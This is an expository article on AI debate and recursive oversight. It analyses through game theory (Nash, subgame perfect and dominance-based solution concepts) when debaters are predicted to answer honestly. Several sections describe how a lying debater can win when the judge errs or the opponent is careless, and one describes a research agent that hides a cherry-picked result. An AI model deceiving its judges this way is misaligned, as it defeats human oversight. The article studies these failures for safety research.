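# Subgame perfection and iterated dominance as predictors of honest play in debate and recursive oversight

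## Debate and recursive oversight as games

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Debate is one of a family of methods called recursive oversight, in which AI systems check the work of other AI systems, level by level, until the last piece of work is small enough for a human to check.

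The judge in these schemes does not have the correct answers, so designers rely on incentives. If lies lose and true statements win, systems that learn to win should learn to tell the truth. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to examine whether the incentives work this way. Its main tool here is the solution concept, a rule for predicting which of their possible behaviours the players of a game will choose. Researchers on debate have used several solution concepts, and these do not always predict the same behaviour.

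### Answers too hard to check

The simplest way to teach a system is to show it what to do. When nobody can demonstrate a task, a person can often still grade the attempt. For example, few people could control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where grading fails too, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle for the grader to notice.

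*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the present-day example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write its paper about the most surprising one, which would make the result close to worthless. The instructions may never have mentioned this practice, and even an expert would have trouble detecting it in the finished paper. If the grader rewards the paper, training teaches the agent to do it again. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of giving accurate feedback to a system when the people judging its work lack the skill and time to check it fully.

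### The debate proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed helping the judge with a second system that is rewarded for finding the flaw. In their game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

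The example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line through the tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration for and against the two places. If both are strong players, each steers towards the point where the other is weakest, so a short exchange can be evidence about a tree far too large to read.

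Counting primes gives a cleaner example of the argument. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. For a range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, this takes about a hundred rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number. If Alice's total is true, Bob cannot force a win.

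Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. A judge who can only do quick calculations can, if both debaters play optimally, settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. In a debate of two moves, a claim *q* counts as proved when

∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when Alice has some statement *x* such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge *H* still finds for her. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for all".

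The theorem assumes optimal play and replaces the human with an algorithm that never errs. For real judges, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) relies on what it calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treats this as something to test case by case. The paper reports a small test in which an image classifier, trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two debaters, both computer searches and one of them assigned to lie, then each declared a digit and took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games, so the liar still won about one in nine against this judge. OpenAI also wrote in the accompanying announcement that it had no theoretical guarantee that training would reach optimal play.

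### Checkers for the checkers

An objection can itself be too hard to judge, and so can the reply to it. Irving and colleagues note that answers have flaws, and that the alleged flaws may have flaws of their own. A developer can address this regress by adding AI systems, so that one writes a proof, another criticises the proof, a third criticises the criticism, and a person looks only at what remains in dispute. Li and colleagues report that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning already uses one model to critique a proof and another to critique the critique.

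*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) names two other designs that serve the same purpose without a contest: amplification and recursive reward modelling. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, the AI system answers those, the person assembles the full answer, and the system trains on the result. Recursive reward modelling uses AI assistants, themselves trained on human feedback, to help people evaluate the next system. At every step in all of these designs, a checker whose reward depends on someone's verdict has as much reason to say what pleases that judge as the first system had.

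### A debate about a sum

In a small example debate, Alice has to report the sum 17 + 25 + 38, which is 80, in two steps. She can tell the truth, or she can report 90 and hide the error in either step.

| Report | Step 1 | Step 2 | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 17 + 25 = 42 | 42 + 38 = 80 | none |
| F1 | 17 + 25 = 52 | 52 + 38 = 90 | step 1 |
| F2 | 17 + 25 = 42 | 42 + 38 = 90 | step 2 |

Bob sees both steps and picks one for the judge to check. Bob wins if that step is wrong, and Alice wins otherwise. Bob has to pick a step even when both are right, so picking a step doesn't mean he is claiming it is wrong.

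Alice and Bob are the *players*, the parties whose choices the theory is meant to predict. The judge is a fixed rule that turns a report and a pick into a verdict, so it is not a player. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts debate with a model in which the human is a player who chooses when to oversee. A *payoff* is the number that a player tries to maximize. Here the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1.

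The game is in *extensive form* when it is written as a tree of moves. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, lists what this form must specify: the players, every complete sequence of moves, who moves after each incomplete sequence, and how each player ranks the endings. The sum game has six endings because Alice can make any of three reports and Bob can respond to each with either of two checks. Bob knows Alice's report when he moves, so this is a game of perfect information.

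A *strategy* is a plan that names an action for every situation in which the player could have to move, including situations that never come about. Osborne admits that this definition fits the everyday word badly, since nobody's plan for the day covers what to do after events the plan itself rules out. Alice moves once and has three strategies. Bob chooses between two steps to check after each of her three reports, so he has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. "1-1-2" is the strategy of checking step 1 after T, step 1 after F1 and step 2 after F2.

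The same game in *normal form* is a table with one row for each of Alice's strategies, one column for each of Bob's, and the payoffs in each of the 24 cells. In this form, each player chooses a whole plan before knowing the other's, as Osborne (2005) explains in *Strategic and extensive games*. The table shows every possible result but not the order of moves.

Because one side's gain is always the other's loss, the game is *zero-sum*. Irving and colleagues insisted on this feature for debate. Paying both debaters whenever both seem honest sounds gentler, but nobody has a definition of honesty to pay them by, and the two could agree on a consistent pair of lies. A two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies also has a *value*, a result that John von Neumann proved in 1928. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is Alice's expected payoff when she plays *a* and Bob plays *b*, and both may randomise, then

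max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*b*</sub> *u*(*a*, *b*) = min<sub>*b*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, *b*).

The left side is the most Alice can guarantee herself, the right side is the least Bob can hold her to, and the value is the number they both equal. In the sum example, the value is +1 because the true report wins whatever Bob does. But Alice's payoff depends only on whether she wins, so she earns the same +1 for honestly reporting 80 as for reporting 90 when Bob misses the error. The value alone is therefore not enough to predict her report.

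### Nash equilibrium and the prediction of honest play

Predicting how the players will act requires a solution concept. The most familiar is *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Osborne's survey explains it as a steady state. People play the game repeatedly against changing opponents, learn what opponents do, and eventually have no reason to change their own play. This is roughly what developers hope for at the end of training, when further practice no longer improves either debater.

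In every equilibrium of the sum game, Alice reports the truth, T. If she reports F1, Bob's best reply is to have the false step checked, which leaves her with −1. She would gain by switching to T, which gives her +1, so F1 cannot be part of an equilibrium. The same argument rules out F2. It also rules out randomising over reports that include a lie, because Bob sees the report before he picks. His best reply catches every lie Alice uses, so she would gain by telling the truth on those occasions too. When Alice reports T, she gets +1, the highest possible payoff, and Bob gets −1 whatever he does, so neither can gain by changing strategy. T therefore forms an equilibrium with each of Bob's eight strategies and with any random mixture of them.

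Every Nash equilibrium of the sum is therefore honest. A solution concept predicts honest play in a debate only if every outcome it allows has the true answer. The weaker claim that some allowed outcome has the true answer is easily confused with this one but is much less useful. Suppose the judge could check 17 + 25 but not the second step, so that Bob could only challenge step 1. T would still win, but so would F2. The game would have one equilibrium in which Alice reports 80 and another in which she reports 90, both with the same value of +1. An engineer could prove that "honesty is an equilibrium" of this debate even though a liar could win it every time.

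Nash equilibrium also does not determine which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several. Osborne gives a game in which two players each pick B or C and earn 1 each if both pick B, 2 each if both pick C, and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, although both players would prefer the one where they pick C. In a debate, the training process determines which equilibrium is reached, and the developer cannot simply choose the honest one.

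Irving and colleagues (2018) hoped that in "all Nash equilibria" of the debate game, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They referred to Nash equilibria rather than optimal play because they were also considering versions where the debaters speak at the same time, and because debaters of limited ability may act as if they could not see the whole game. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) complains that the 2018 paper never formalised or analysed its game. That is too harsh on the PSPACE theorem, which is a proof about optimal play against a specified kind of judge. But the complaint is fair for debates before human judges, because the paper does not prove that their equilibria are honest.

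Sornwanee's own model shows that a solution concept can give a definite prediction without predicting honest answers. In the model, AI agents take turns answering a question with two possible answers, each seeing the earlier answers, and then argue for the answers they gave. Sornwanee considers the case where the truth is slightly easier to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Under subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium, Sornwanee derives that all the agents answer truthfully if their number is even and falsely if it is odd.

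The most developed practical use of the strong form is the argument by Buhl and colleagues for how a developer might one day show that an AI research agent is safe. They separate the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing strategy, from the claim that in any such equilibrium the system errs in no more than a small fraction of cases. A solution concept is relevant only to the second claim. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of most of the theory. In the standard model, the debater who proposes an answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is true, but this does not imply that any learner will find it.

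Honest play requires less than honesty in the ordinary sense. It means giving the true answer and supporting or attacking claims only according to whether they are true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with any of several arguments and can choose among them for a purpose of its own. In the protocol they study, small biases in the debater's reports do not change the verdict, but the information they reveal about a matter outside the question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

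### The Bob who would not have caught her

Alice tells the truth in all eight equilibria of the sum, but Bob's strategy is different in each. Two of his strategies, 1-1-2 and 2-1-2, catch both lies. Four catch one lie and miss the other. The remaining two, 1-2-1 and 2-2-1, miss both, because they send the judge to the correct step after either lie. In the six equilibria where Bob misses at least one lie, Alice could tell a lie he misses and still get +1, the same payoff as for the truth, so she has no strict incentive to tell the truth.

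The difference appears if Alice gets a tiny bonus for reporting 90, perhaps because a judge elsewhere likes round numbers. She still tells the truth against 1-1-2, since lying would lose her the game. But she now lies against 1-2-1, so the pair of T and 1-2-1 is no longer an equilibrium.

Bob's careless strategy can be part of a Nash equilibrium because Nash equilibrium only requires a strategy to be a best response to what the opponent actually does. While Alice always reports T, Bob's instructions for F1 and F2 are never used, so bad ones don't lower his payoff. Irving and colleagues worried about the same failure in training, where both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. In his textbook, Osborne calls Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory for games with a sequence of moves. One remedy,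 subgame perfect equilibrium, requires Bob's reply to be a best response after every report, including those Alice never makes. Another is to eliminate weakly dominated strategies from the payoff table, which removes 1-2-1 because 1-1-2 never does worse and does better if Alice ever lies.

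## Subgame perfect equilibrium in sequential debate

A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains after a given point, including all possible moves and final payoffs. The sum game has four subgames: the whole game, and one after each of the reports T, F1 and F2, where only Bob still has a move. Strategies form a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if they give a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) credit the concept to the economist Reinhard Selten, who wanted to exclude threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.

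Bob's best reply is step 1 after F1, step 2 after F2, and either step after T, where he loses anyway. Alice can foresee this, so she reports 80. The game has two subgame perfect equilibria, T with 1-1-2 and T with 2-1-2. The other six Nash equilibria are not subgame perfect, because in each of them Bob would miss at least one lie if Alice told it.

This way of solving a game is called *backward induction*. We start at a point where every available move ends the game, pick the best move for the player whose turn it is, and replace that point and everything after it with the move's payoffs. We repeat this on the smaller tree until only the starting point remains. If two moves tie, we can pick either. Apt and Simon prove that the different runs of this procedure produce exactly the subgame perfect equilibria. Every finite game of perfect information therefore has at least one subgame perfect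 equilibrium, and it has only one if no two endings give the same payoff to a player who could still choose between them. The sum has two because its only tie is Bob's choice after T.

### Credible refutations, unchanged value

Subgame perfection makes Bob's refutations credible. Against 1-1-2 or 2-1-2, a bonus for reporting 90 would have to be more than 2 before Alice did better by lying, while any bonus is enough against 1-2-1. A careless plan like 1-2-1 amounts to a promise to let lies pass, which Bob would have no reason to keep once Alice had lied.

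Requiring subgame perfection also changes the payoffs in many games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 units and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Any split can occur in a Nash equilibrium, because the second player can plan to refuse anything worse. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the first player offers the second only one unit or none.

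Nothing like this can happen in a finite two-player zero-sum game, because each player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, a result that Apt and Simon trace to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Subgame perfect equilibria are Nash equilibria, so they have the same value. Subgame perfection therefore can't fix a debate in which some lie is unbeatable. In the version of the sum where the judge can check only the first step, Bob has no refutation of F2 for subgame perfection to make credible, and both T and F2 belong to subgame perfect equilibria.

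Subgame perfect equilibrium also does not predict whether a losing debater will be honest. Backward induction predicts that Alice gives the true answer, but after T, Bob loses whatever he does. In a debate that let him say more, he could attack a true claim or invent an objection without doing any worse.

### Alternating moves as "there exists" and "for all"

In any finite game of perfect information that ends in a win for one of two players, one of them can force the win. We can find out which by labeling each ending A if Alice wins there and B if Bob does, then working backwards. A point where Alice moves gets an A if at least one of her moves leads to an A, and a point where Bob moves gets an A only if all of his moves do. All other points get a B. If the starting point gets an A, Alice has a winning strategy, and otherwise Bob does.

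"At least one" and "every" are the logical quantifiers ∃ and ∀, and their order matters for the same reason that turn order matters in a game. Suppose two players each name heads or tails, and one wins if the names match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever speaks second can always win. The statement ∀*y* ∃*z* : *z* ≠ *y* is true because the player choosing *z* has already heard *y*, while ∃*z* ∀*y* : *z* ≠ *y* is false because *z* is chosen first and *y* can then match it.

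Irving and colleagues use this correspondence to measure how much a debate adds to the problems its judge can solve. Their judge *H* runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and with each extra statement in the debate, the class of problems the judge can solve is at least as large as before.

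| Statements | Condition for Alice to win | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| one | ∃*x* : *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| two | ∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| a fixed number *n* | *n* alternating quantifiers | Σ<sub>*n*</sub>P |
| a number that grows polynomially with the question | alternating quantifiers, as many as there are statements | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone. NP contains the problems where the judge can check a solution that somebody else supplies, such as a completed sudoku. Σ<sub>2</sub>P, Σ<sub>3</sub>P and so on are levels of the *polynomial hierarchy*. The holiday question is an example of what the second level adds. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice wins a two-statement debate only by naming the best one, because otherwise Bob would name a better one.

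For the last row of the table, take any problem in PSPACE and any yes-or-no question *q* belonging to it. A standard theorem, which Irving and colleagues take from a textbook by Michael Sipser, lets us write "the answer to *q* is yes" as

∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … : *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1,

where the number and length of the statements grow only polynomially. Let Alice choose each statement that follows an ∃ and Bob each one that follows a ∀. When they finish, the judge runs *H* once on the statements they made.

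We can solve this game backwards. With every statement but the last fixed, the label at that point is A exactly when the formula with only its last quantifier is true. One step earlier, the label is A exactly when the formula with its last two quantifiers is true. At the start, all the quantifiers are back in place, so the label is A exactly when the answer to *q* is yes. Alice therefore wins under optimal play if and only if the claim she defends is true.

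Alice can also defend a "no". Negating the formula swaps the ∃ and ∀ quantifiers, which gives a debate where Bob speaks first. If Alice must commit to "yes" or "no" before the debate starts, the true answer is worth +1 to her and the false one −1, so she answers truthfully in every equilibrium.

Debates with such a judge can only solve problems in PSPACE, because a computer could work out all the labels by following one line of the debate at a time and reusing its memory for the next. This takes little memory but a lot of time, since even a debate of a hundred one-bit statements has 2<sup>100</sup> possible transcripts. The judge reads only one transcript, but the debaters have to do the search, which is a serious problem if their computation is limited. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Their most natural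 example is the board game Go, where two systems can debate whether a position is winning by playing it out, and the judge only needs to enforce the rules and count the score.

### Truth-promoting debates

Under the PSPACE theorem, the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, fix the kind of judge and look for the questions on which optimal debaters answer truthfully. In their model, chance picks a state of the world *w*, which both debaters see. The debaters choose answers, simultaneously in the basic version, and then take turns making arguments. The judge may run one experiment on the world before dividing the reward.

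Kovařík and Carey call the exchange after the answers the *argumentation phase*. Both debaters know the world and hear every argument, so this phase is a zero-sum game of perfect information and has a value for each pair of answers. Backward induction can then replace the whole phase with its value in one large step, leaving only the choice of answers to analyse.

Let τ(*q*, *a*, *w*) measure how far an answer *a* is from the truth. A debate is *ε-truth-promoting* in world *w* if, for every Nash equilibrium and every dialogue that can occur in it, the winning answer *o* satisfies

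τ(*q*, *o*, *w*) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0 the debate is simply *truth-promoting*. One honest equilibrium is not enough for this.

To get concrete results, Kovařík and Carey study *feature debates*. The world is a list of features with values between 0 and 1, the question asks for a number that depends on some of them, and an argument consists of revealing one feature. Each debater makes *N* arguments. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and ends with an estimate *f̂* based on the revealed features. If the answers were *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the first debater's payoff is

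*u*<sub>1</sub> = |*f̂* − *a*<sub>2</sub>| − |*f̂* − *a*<sub>1</sub>|,

so whoever answered closer to the estimate wins. The second debater gets −*u*<sub>1</sub>.

A feature debate is truth-promoting whenever the question depends on no more than *N* features. Either debater alone can then reveal all of them, which forces the judge's estimate to match the truth.

One more feature can break this result. Suppose each debater has two arguments and the question is whether an odd number of three features equal 1, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A judge who has seen only two of the three still thinks the chances are even. Neither debater can reveal all three alone, and either can use both turns on irrelevant features, so the only optimal answer is ½, although the truth is always 0 or 1. Kovařík and Carey give another example, in which the error is as large as possible. Each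 debater has *N* arguments, and the question is whether *N* + 1 features, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, all equal exactly 1. Even when they do, one debater can keep the last feature hidden, so the judge's estimate stays at 0 and the optimal answer is 0.

The number of rounds a debate needs also depends on how many turns a dishonest debater can make the honest one spend on replies. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an "unlikely problem" and an "equally unlikely fix". A losing debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate collapses, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the fix. The questions can also be built so that the problem takes one turn to reveal and the fix takes *k*, so a debate that looks long enough for a question may not be.

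Optimal play may also fail to single out one answer. In some feature debates, the judge's final estimate under optimal play depends on who argues last. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the speaking order is random, every answer between the two possible estimates is then equally good for the debaters. In an extreme case, where each new feature completely changes the judge's mind, practically all answers from 0 to 1 are optimal. They therefore suggest checking whether reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot. If it does, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting, because the error under optimal play can be at least half the distance between the two estimates.

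When the arguments are statistically independent pieces of evidence, their order no longer matters and there is only one optimal answer, but it can still be false. If evidence is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, independent arguments add up. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and has three arguments of strength 2 for it and ten of strength 1 against it. All the arguments together give 6 − 10 = −4, a probability of about 2%. If each debater can make only three arguments, the ones the judge hears add up to 6 − 3 = 3, a probability of about 95%, so both debaters will answer 95%.

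The prediction of honest answers also requires a judge who ranks the final positions correctly, even if that judge could not have found the answer alone. The sum game has only six endings, so we can check what happens if the judge gives the wrong verdict at exactly one of them. If the judge accepts the false step of F1 or F2, Bob can no longer defeat that lie, and Alice may tell it. *Soundness*, the property that a false claim can be defeated, then fails. If the judge rejects a step of T, Bob can beat the truth by picking that step, so Alice loses whatever she reports. In this case *completeness* fails, the property that a true claim can be defended. The two remaining mistakes give Bob the win when he picks the correct step of a false report, which does no harm because he could have won by picking the false step.

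So with four of the six possible mistakes, subgame perfection no longer predicts honest play. In all four cases a debater still does as well by telling the truth as by telling any lie, so an honest equilibrium exists alongside a dishonest one.

### Reasoning after an irrational move

In the sum game, Bob moves last, so he doesn't need to predict what Alice will do. In longer games, backward induction relies on what each player expects the other to do next, and players must keep these expectations even after a move that backward induction ruled out. Game theorists usually discuss this problem with the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Apt and Simon give a six-move version with the following payoffs.

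| Stops | Payoff to first player | Payoff to second player |
|---|---|---|
| first player, move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second player, move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| first player, move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| second player, move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| first player, move 5 | 5 | 3 |
| second player, move 6 | 4 | 6 |
| nobody | 6 | 5 |

At move 6 the second player prefers 6 to 5 and stops. The first player foresees this and stops at move 5, getting 5 instead of 4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so the first player stops immediately and takes 1, although both would do far better by continuing to the end.

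Now suppose the first player continues at move 1. According to backward induction, the second player should stop at move 2, because the first player will stop at move 3. But a first player who reasoned like that would have stopped at move 1. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, works through some conclusions the second player could draw. One is that the first player stops or continues at random. Continuing is then worth at least ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5 to the second player, while stopping is worth only 2. If the first player expects the second to think this way, continuing at move 1 was sensible.

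Robert Aumann's theorem seems to contradict this. *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that play reaches the backward induction outcome if the players have common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) states more exactly that it must be common knowledge that each player would act rationally at every point, even at points the player knows play will not reach. Aumann calls the objection about the centipede unsound and adds a proof for that game that doesn't rely on unreached points. The proof is that if some move were the last that play could reach, the player moving just before it would know this and would do better to stop one move earlier.

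Ben-Porath replaces knowledge with certainty, meaning belief with probability 1, which unlike knowledge can turn out to be wrong. He cites a proof by Philip Reny that the players cannot still have common certainty of rationality after the first player continues, and he puts no restrictions on what they believe from then on. Under this weaker assumption, several outcomes are compatible with common certainty of rationality at the start. In a centipede game with four moves, only the last two endings are excluded. Robert Stalnaker also built a model where common knowledge of rationality does not produce the backward induction outcome. Joseph Halpern later showed that Stalnaker and Aumann could both be right, because they had different interpretations of what it means to be rational "if this point were reached".

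The theorems are therefore compatible, and Ben-Porath's assumptions seem to fit a debate better. A debater can have strong evidence about how its opponent plays, but training doesn't give it knowledge that could never turn out to be wrong.

Backward induction can be derived from weaker assumptions than Aumann's. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) gives a minimal condition in Aumann's framework, that each player knows the others will be rational at later points, whatever they did earlier. Ben-Porath instead assumes common certainty that every move carries a small chance of a slip. The players can then explain a surprising move as an accident and keep trusting each other's reasoning. This is less convincing for a debater that has learned to lie, because its first lie is not an accident and makes another more likely.

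### What a zero-sum game guarantees

The total payoff in the centipede game grows from 1 to 11 as play goes on, so the game is not zero-sum and a player can gain from the other's willingness to continue. In a debate between two players with opposed interests, a debater in a winning position doesn't need to know what the opponent is thinking.

Every equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is a *security strategy*, which guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, rational or not. By itself, this guarantee applies only from the start of the game. Bob's strategy 1-2-1 guarantees him −1, the game's value to him at the start, but gives up a certain win if Alice reports F1. Ben-Porath points out, however, that in a game of perfect information a player can choose a single strategy that secures the best guaranteed payoff in every subgame. Strategy 1-1-2 does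 this for Bob, and he can use it without asking why Alice lied or whether she will be rational afterwards.

In the hundred-round prime-counting debate, once Alice gives a false total, Bob always has a false half-count to pick, whether Alice is confused, strategic or answering at random. The objection about irrational moves therefore does not affect the PSPACE theorem, which is about what optimal play can force.

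The reply depends on the payoffs being opposed, so it doesn't help with Sornwanee's model, where the AI agents all slightly prefer the human to be wrong. It also assumes that debaters can find an optimal strategy. The guarantee is weaker if they play only approximately optimally.

Even where the guarantee holds, it protects an honest debater but doesn't show that debaters will be honest. If Alice believes that Bob is careless, she can expect to win with F1 as surely as with T. Where honesty guarantees something less than a win, lying can yield a strictly higher payoff. Suppose the true answer in a feature debate is 0, and the opponent gives that answer but argues badly. A debater who also answers 0 gets a payoff of 0. A debater who answers 1 and moves the judge's estimate to 1 gets |1 − 0| − |1 − 1| = 1. The honest strategy still guarantees 0 against every opponent, but a debater who expects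 this opponent does better by lying.

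## Elimination of dominated strategies in debate

Backward induction needs a tree of moves, but elimination of dominated strategies needs only the payoff table. Its basic rule is that a player should not use a strategy if another is better. In the sum game, Bob's pick after T doesn't affect the payoffs, so we can describe each of his plans by his replies to F1 and F2 alone, which merges his eight strategies into four. Plan 12, for example, checks step 1 after F1 and step 2 after F2. The table gives Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are the negatives of these.

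| Alice's report | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| F2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

"Better" can have two meanings here. Alice's strategy *a* *strictly dominates* *a*′ if

*u*(*a*, *b*) > *u*(*a*′, *b*) for every strategy *b* of Bob's.

Strategy *a* *weakly dominates* *a*′ if *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*) for every *b*, with strict inequality for at least one *b*. We compare Bob's strategies in the same way. In *iterated elimination*, we delete dominated strategies, look for newly dominated ones in the smaller table, and repeat until none remain.

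No strategy in this table is strictly dominated. F1 earns as much as T against 21 and 22, F2 earns as much as T against 11 and 21, and all four of Bob's plans earn −1 against T. No mixture of reports strictly dominates a lie either, because none can earn more than the 1 that a lie earns when Bob misses it. Eliminating strictly dominated strategies therefore does not rule out lying, even though Bob has a plan that catches every lie.

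One round of weak dominance is enough. T never does worse than a lie and does better whenever Bob catches the lie, so we delete F1 and F2. Plan 12 catches both lies and each of the other plans misses at least one, so we delete 11, 21 and 22. Only T and 12 remain. In the full table with eight columns, Bob would keep 1-1-2 and 2-1-2, the same two plans that belong to subgame perfect equilibria.

Like subgame perfection, elimination does not rule out F2 when the judge can check only the first step. F2 then earns the same payoff as T against every opposing strategy, so neither dominates the other and both remain.

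### Ties in sequential games

Some of the ties in the table come from the order of moves. Plans 11 and 21 differ only in Bob's reply to F1, so they lead to the same ending whenever Alice reports anything else. In any sequential game, two plans that differ at a single point give the same result against any opposing strategy that keeps play from reaching that point. Strict dominance requires a better result against every opposing strategy, so one of the two plans can strictly dominate the other only if play reaches that point whatever the opponent does. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) lists zero-sum games, auctions and voting among the many games of interest with payoff ties that randomly chosen payoffs would not produce.

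Other ties arise because the judge only declares a winner. No payoff is higher than a win, so no strategy can strictly dominate one that ever wins. Strict dominance can therefore delete only strategies that lose to every opponent. Apt and Simon write out the table for a game in which one player names heads or tails and the other, having heard the choice, wins by naming the opposite side. The second player can always answer heads, always answer tails, copy, or say the opposite. Saying the opposite always wins and copying always loses, so strict dominance deletes copying. Always answering heads is also a poor strategy, but it survives because it wins if the first player says tails.

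Strict dominance can therefore eliminate only lies that lose even if Bob picks his objections as badly as possible, and a judge would hardly need a debate to reject those.

### The number of rounds

Ewerhart (2001), in *Iterated Weak Dominance in Strictly Competitive Games of Perfect Information*, proves that if a finite game of this kind has *n* possible outcomes, then *n* − 1 rounds of weak elimination leave only strategies that all lead to the same outcome. Each round must delete every weakly dominated strategy of both players. This bound does not depend on the length of the debate. "Strictly competitive" means that the two players rank the outcomes in opposite orders, as they do in any zero-sum game. Endings with the same payoffs count as one outcome, so the sum game has six endings but only two outcomes.

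If the only outcomes are a win for Alice and a win for Bob, then by backward induction one of them has a strategy that always wins. Suppose it is Alice, and call the strategy *w*. Any strategy *s* of hers that does not always win must lose to some strategy *b* of Bob's. Since *w* never does worse than *s* and does better against *b*, it weakly dominates *s*. The first round of elimination therefore deletes all of Alice's strategies except those that always win, which nothing can dominate. Alice then wins against every strategy Bob has left. The same argument applies if Bob has the winning strategy.

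So one round of elimination solves every finite win-or-lose debate with perfect information. If every lie loses to some reply and the truth has a defence against all replies, all of Alice's remaining strategies begin with the true answer. This applies to the sum game, the hundred-round debate about primes and the debates in the PSPACE theorem, provided Alice commits to her answer at the start.

With three outcomes, one round of elimination may not be enough. Suppose Alice has told the truth, and Bob can concede or raise a false objection. If he objects, Alice gives either a good answer, which convinces the judge, or a bad one, which loses her the debate. The judge also penalizes Bob for a failed objection, so Alice earns 2 instead of 1.

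| | Bob concedes | Bob objects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice would answer well | 1 | 2 |
| Alice would answer badly | 1 | −1 |

In the first round, we can delete only Alice's bad answer. Both of Bob's choices survive because objecting is better than conceding against a bad answer and worse against a good one. In the second round, only the good answer is left, so Bob loses 2 by objecting and 1 by conceding. We delete the objection, and Bob concedes.

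The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose Alice cannot force her best outcome, but one of Bob's strategies allows it. Then that strategy includes a mistake after which she can force it. The first round deletes the strategies with which Alice would fail to do so. Against those that remain, Bob would do at least as well, and sometimes better, by playing safe from that point on, so the second round deletes his strategy. If neither player can force their best outcome, two rounds therefore remove at least two outcomes, Alice's best and Bob's best. If one of them can, a single round solves the game, as in the win-or-lose case. The whole process therefore takes at most *n* − 1 rounds, and Ewerhart uses a variant of the centipede game to show that no smaller number works for every game.

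Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, gives the history of the result. Moulin and Gretlein had shown that finitely many rounds of deletion solve these games. Ewerhart (2000), in *Chess-like Games Are Dominance Solvable in at Most Two Steps*, then proved the case of three outcomes, and he conjectured the general rule, which he later proved. The proof cannot simply cut branches and start again, because the table left after a round of deletion may not be the table of any game tree.

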